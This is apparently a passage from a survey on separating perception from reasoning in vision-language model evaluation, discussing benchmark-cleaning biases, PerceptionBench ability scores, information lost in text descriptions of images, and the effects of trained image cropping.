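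One of B-Clean's two biases is that it discards good questions when a model guesses the right answer. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions that need the image.

Second, the cleaning keeps questions whose wording misleads the models and removes those whose wording helps. A model that relies on the wording will repeat its wrong answer even when it has the image. This could explain why GPT-5.1 scored only 15.4% on the kept MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. A cleaned benchmark can therefore understate how well a model uses images, as can VQA-CP, whose common answers differ between training and test.

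Asadi and colleagues warn that the cleaned scores apply only to the models used in the filtering, so adding a new model means filtering again and recalculating the old scores. A simpler approach is to keep every question and publish each model's answers with and without the image. Anyone can then apply a filter that suits the models they want to compare.

### A test of perception alone

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built *PerceptionBench* to measure perception directly, which none of these repairs does. They examined leading models' answers on 42 existing benchmarks, found where each failed answer first went wrong, and grouped the perceptual failures under ten abilities, such as counting, judging depth and reading text. They then wrote 3,000 short-answer questions, each meant to test one ability while requiring little reasoning or knowledge. None of the 16 models they tested reached 60%.

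*Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (Yao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists the official scores as of 21 September 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol led with 59.7%, followed by Kimi K3 (58.5%), Claude Fable 5 (57.2%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (56.2%). The list had no GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models, but it does allow a comparison between two successive OpenAI models.

| Ability | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Locating things | 65.8% | 76.7% |
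| Fine-grained recognition | 47.2% | 55.9% |
| Counting | 55.8% | 62.4% |
| Reading text | 56.5% | 54.9% |
| Avoiding hallucination | 34.7% | 26.9% |
| All ten abilities | 55.8% | 59.7% |

The total score rose 3.9 points, but one ability rose 11 points and another fell 8. If GPT-5.6 Sol also scored higher on a visual reasoning benchmark, the effect of its perception on that score would depend on which abilities the benchmark needs. With about 300 questions per ability, differences of less than about 8 points could be due to chance.

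PerceptionBench isn't a pure test of perception either, since a stronger reasoner corrected 13–20% of four models' errors on it in the headroom tests by Yang and colleagues. Scores below 60% partly reflect the designers' choice of hard questions, so they don't mean that these models misread 40% of everyday images.

### What a written description leaves out

The perfect-perception test and the reasoner swap both usually convert the image into text, which can lose information. A curve, a texture or the exact height of a bar may be easy to see but hard to describe.

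*How Much Vision Does Multimodal Reasoning Need?* measured this by giving the same text-only reasoner, Qwen3-8B, different written descriptions of each image. It compared the results with those from a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, that received the images directly.

| Input | ChartQA | MMMU-Pro, questions inside the image |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 1% | 21% |
| Text extracted from the image | 0% | 21% |
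| Text, tables and layout | 15% | 31% |
| The VLM's description, question unseen | 21% | 34% |
| The VLM's description, question seen | 29% | 29% |
| Several rounds of tools and descriptions | 33% | 45% |
| The VLM answers directly from the image | 40% | 25% |

On charts, the small VLM answered more accurately from the image than the larger text-only reasoner did from any of the written descriptions. Judging the VLM's perception by its question-blind descriptions would greatly underestimate it. On MMMU-Pro, the reasoner did better with the descriptions than the VLM did answering directly, presumably because the questions need more knowledge and reasoning, which the reasoner supplied. Most of these figures rest on about 100 questions, so only the larger differences are reliable.

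The input format can also matter, since two of the models Ogata and colleagues tested did worse with a perfect written list of attributes than with the pictures.

The best reply to this objection is the check by Yang and colleagues described earlier, in which models' scores when answering from their own descriptions of the images closely tracked their scores when answering from the images ($R^2 = 0.97$).

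This supports using descriptions for averages over many benchmarks, but not on every benchmark, because a large loss on charts could disappear in the average and the two runs may still disagree on many individual questions.

Researchers should therefore run the check on the same benchmark for both the old and new models, and report how many answers changed. If both models lose about the same amount of accuracy when they answer from their descriptions, the loss mostly cancels out of the comparison. Supplying the true content along with the image, rather than replacing it, also avoids some of the loss, though the model may then ignore one of the two.

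### Scenes with no true description

Complete and correct scene descriptions exist for generated images, such as CLEVR's, and approximate ones exist for annotated photographs. Most other images have none, and it isn't always clear what one would contain.

Ogata and colleagues faced this limit. They could supply true attributes for their generated animals but not for their second dataset, photographs of 297 newly described species, because no list of defining attributes was available. Instead, they improved the models' reasoning by making them propose attributes, eliminate those the counterexamples shared, and apply the rest, each in a separate call.

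The guidance raised Qwen3-VL-32B's balanced accuracy from 0.961 to 0.992 when the counterexamples were only distantly related to the target species. When they belonged to the same genus and looked much more alike, accuracy barely changed, from 0.722 to 0.723. Ogata and colleagues suggest that the model is limited in those cases by how well it perceives subtle differences. This is weaker evidence than a perfect-perception test would provide, because the guidance may not have been the kind of help those comparisons needed.

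Another option is to annotate a sample, as Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did with 209 puzzles. A stronger model's description can also replace the true one, but this introduces that model's mistakes.

### When a model looks again

The hardest objection is that perception and reasoning may not be separate steps. A model may look at a picture, identify what information it still needs, and look again. What it sees the second time depends on how well it reasoned, so $p$ is not independent of $r$.

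Yao and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B to request up to three crops of an image, which a tool enlarged by up to four times in each direction. The training task was to find the right button or field in a screenshot. The model first learned by imitating a stronger model, then by RL that also rewarded crops overlapping the target. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout.

The original model scored 46.6% on PerceptionBench, which contains no such tasks. It scored 52.6% after imitation and 59.7% after RL, a gain of 13 points on a perception test with no change to the encoder. Part of the gain comes from better reading, because the crops are larger, and part comes from choosing better where to look, which depends on understanding the question.

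To study the crops, they took the trained model's recorded sessions, changed what the crops showed, and had it answer again.

| What the trained model received besides the original image | PerceptionBench |
|---|---|
| Positions of the crops, but no crops | 49.9% |
| Crops at their original size | 52.2% |
| Enlarged crops | 59.7% |

Enlarging a crop raised the score by 7.5 points, even though it adds no information about the scene. This suggests that much of the benefit came from making details easier for the model to read. But the model had trained on enlarged crops, so it may have done worse with small ones partly because they were unfamiliar.

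The experiment doesn't measure how much the choice of crops contributed to the gain. Giving the original model the trained model's crops could measure this. If the original model then did nearly as well as the trained model, the trained model's advantage would come from choosing better crops. If it did no better than before, the advantage would come from making better use of what the crops show.

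Even with such a swap, whether choosing crops counts as "perception" or "reasoning" would depend on how the terms are defined. Researchers can avoid having to pick a label by reporting three numbers for a model that looks at the image again: the gain from better crops with the same answering model, the gain from a better answering model with the same crops, and the part of the gain that appears only when both change.
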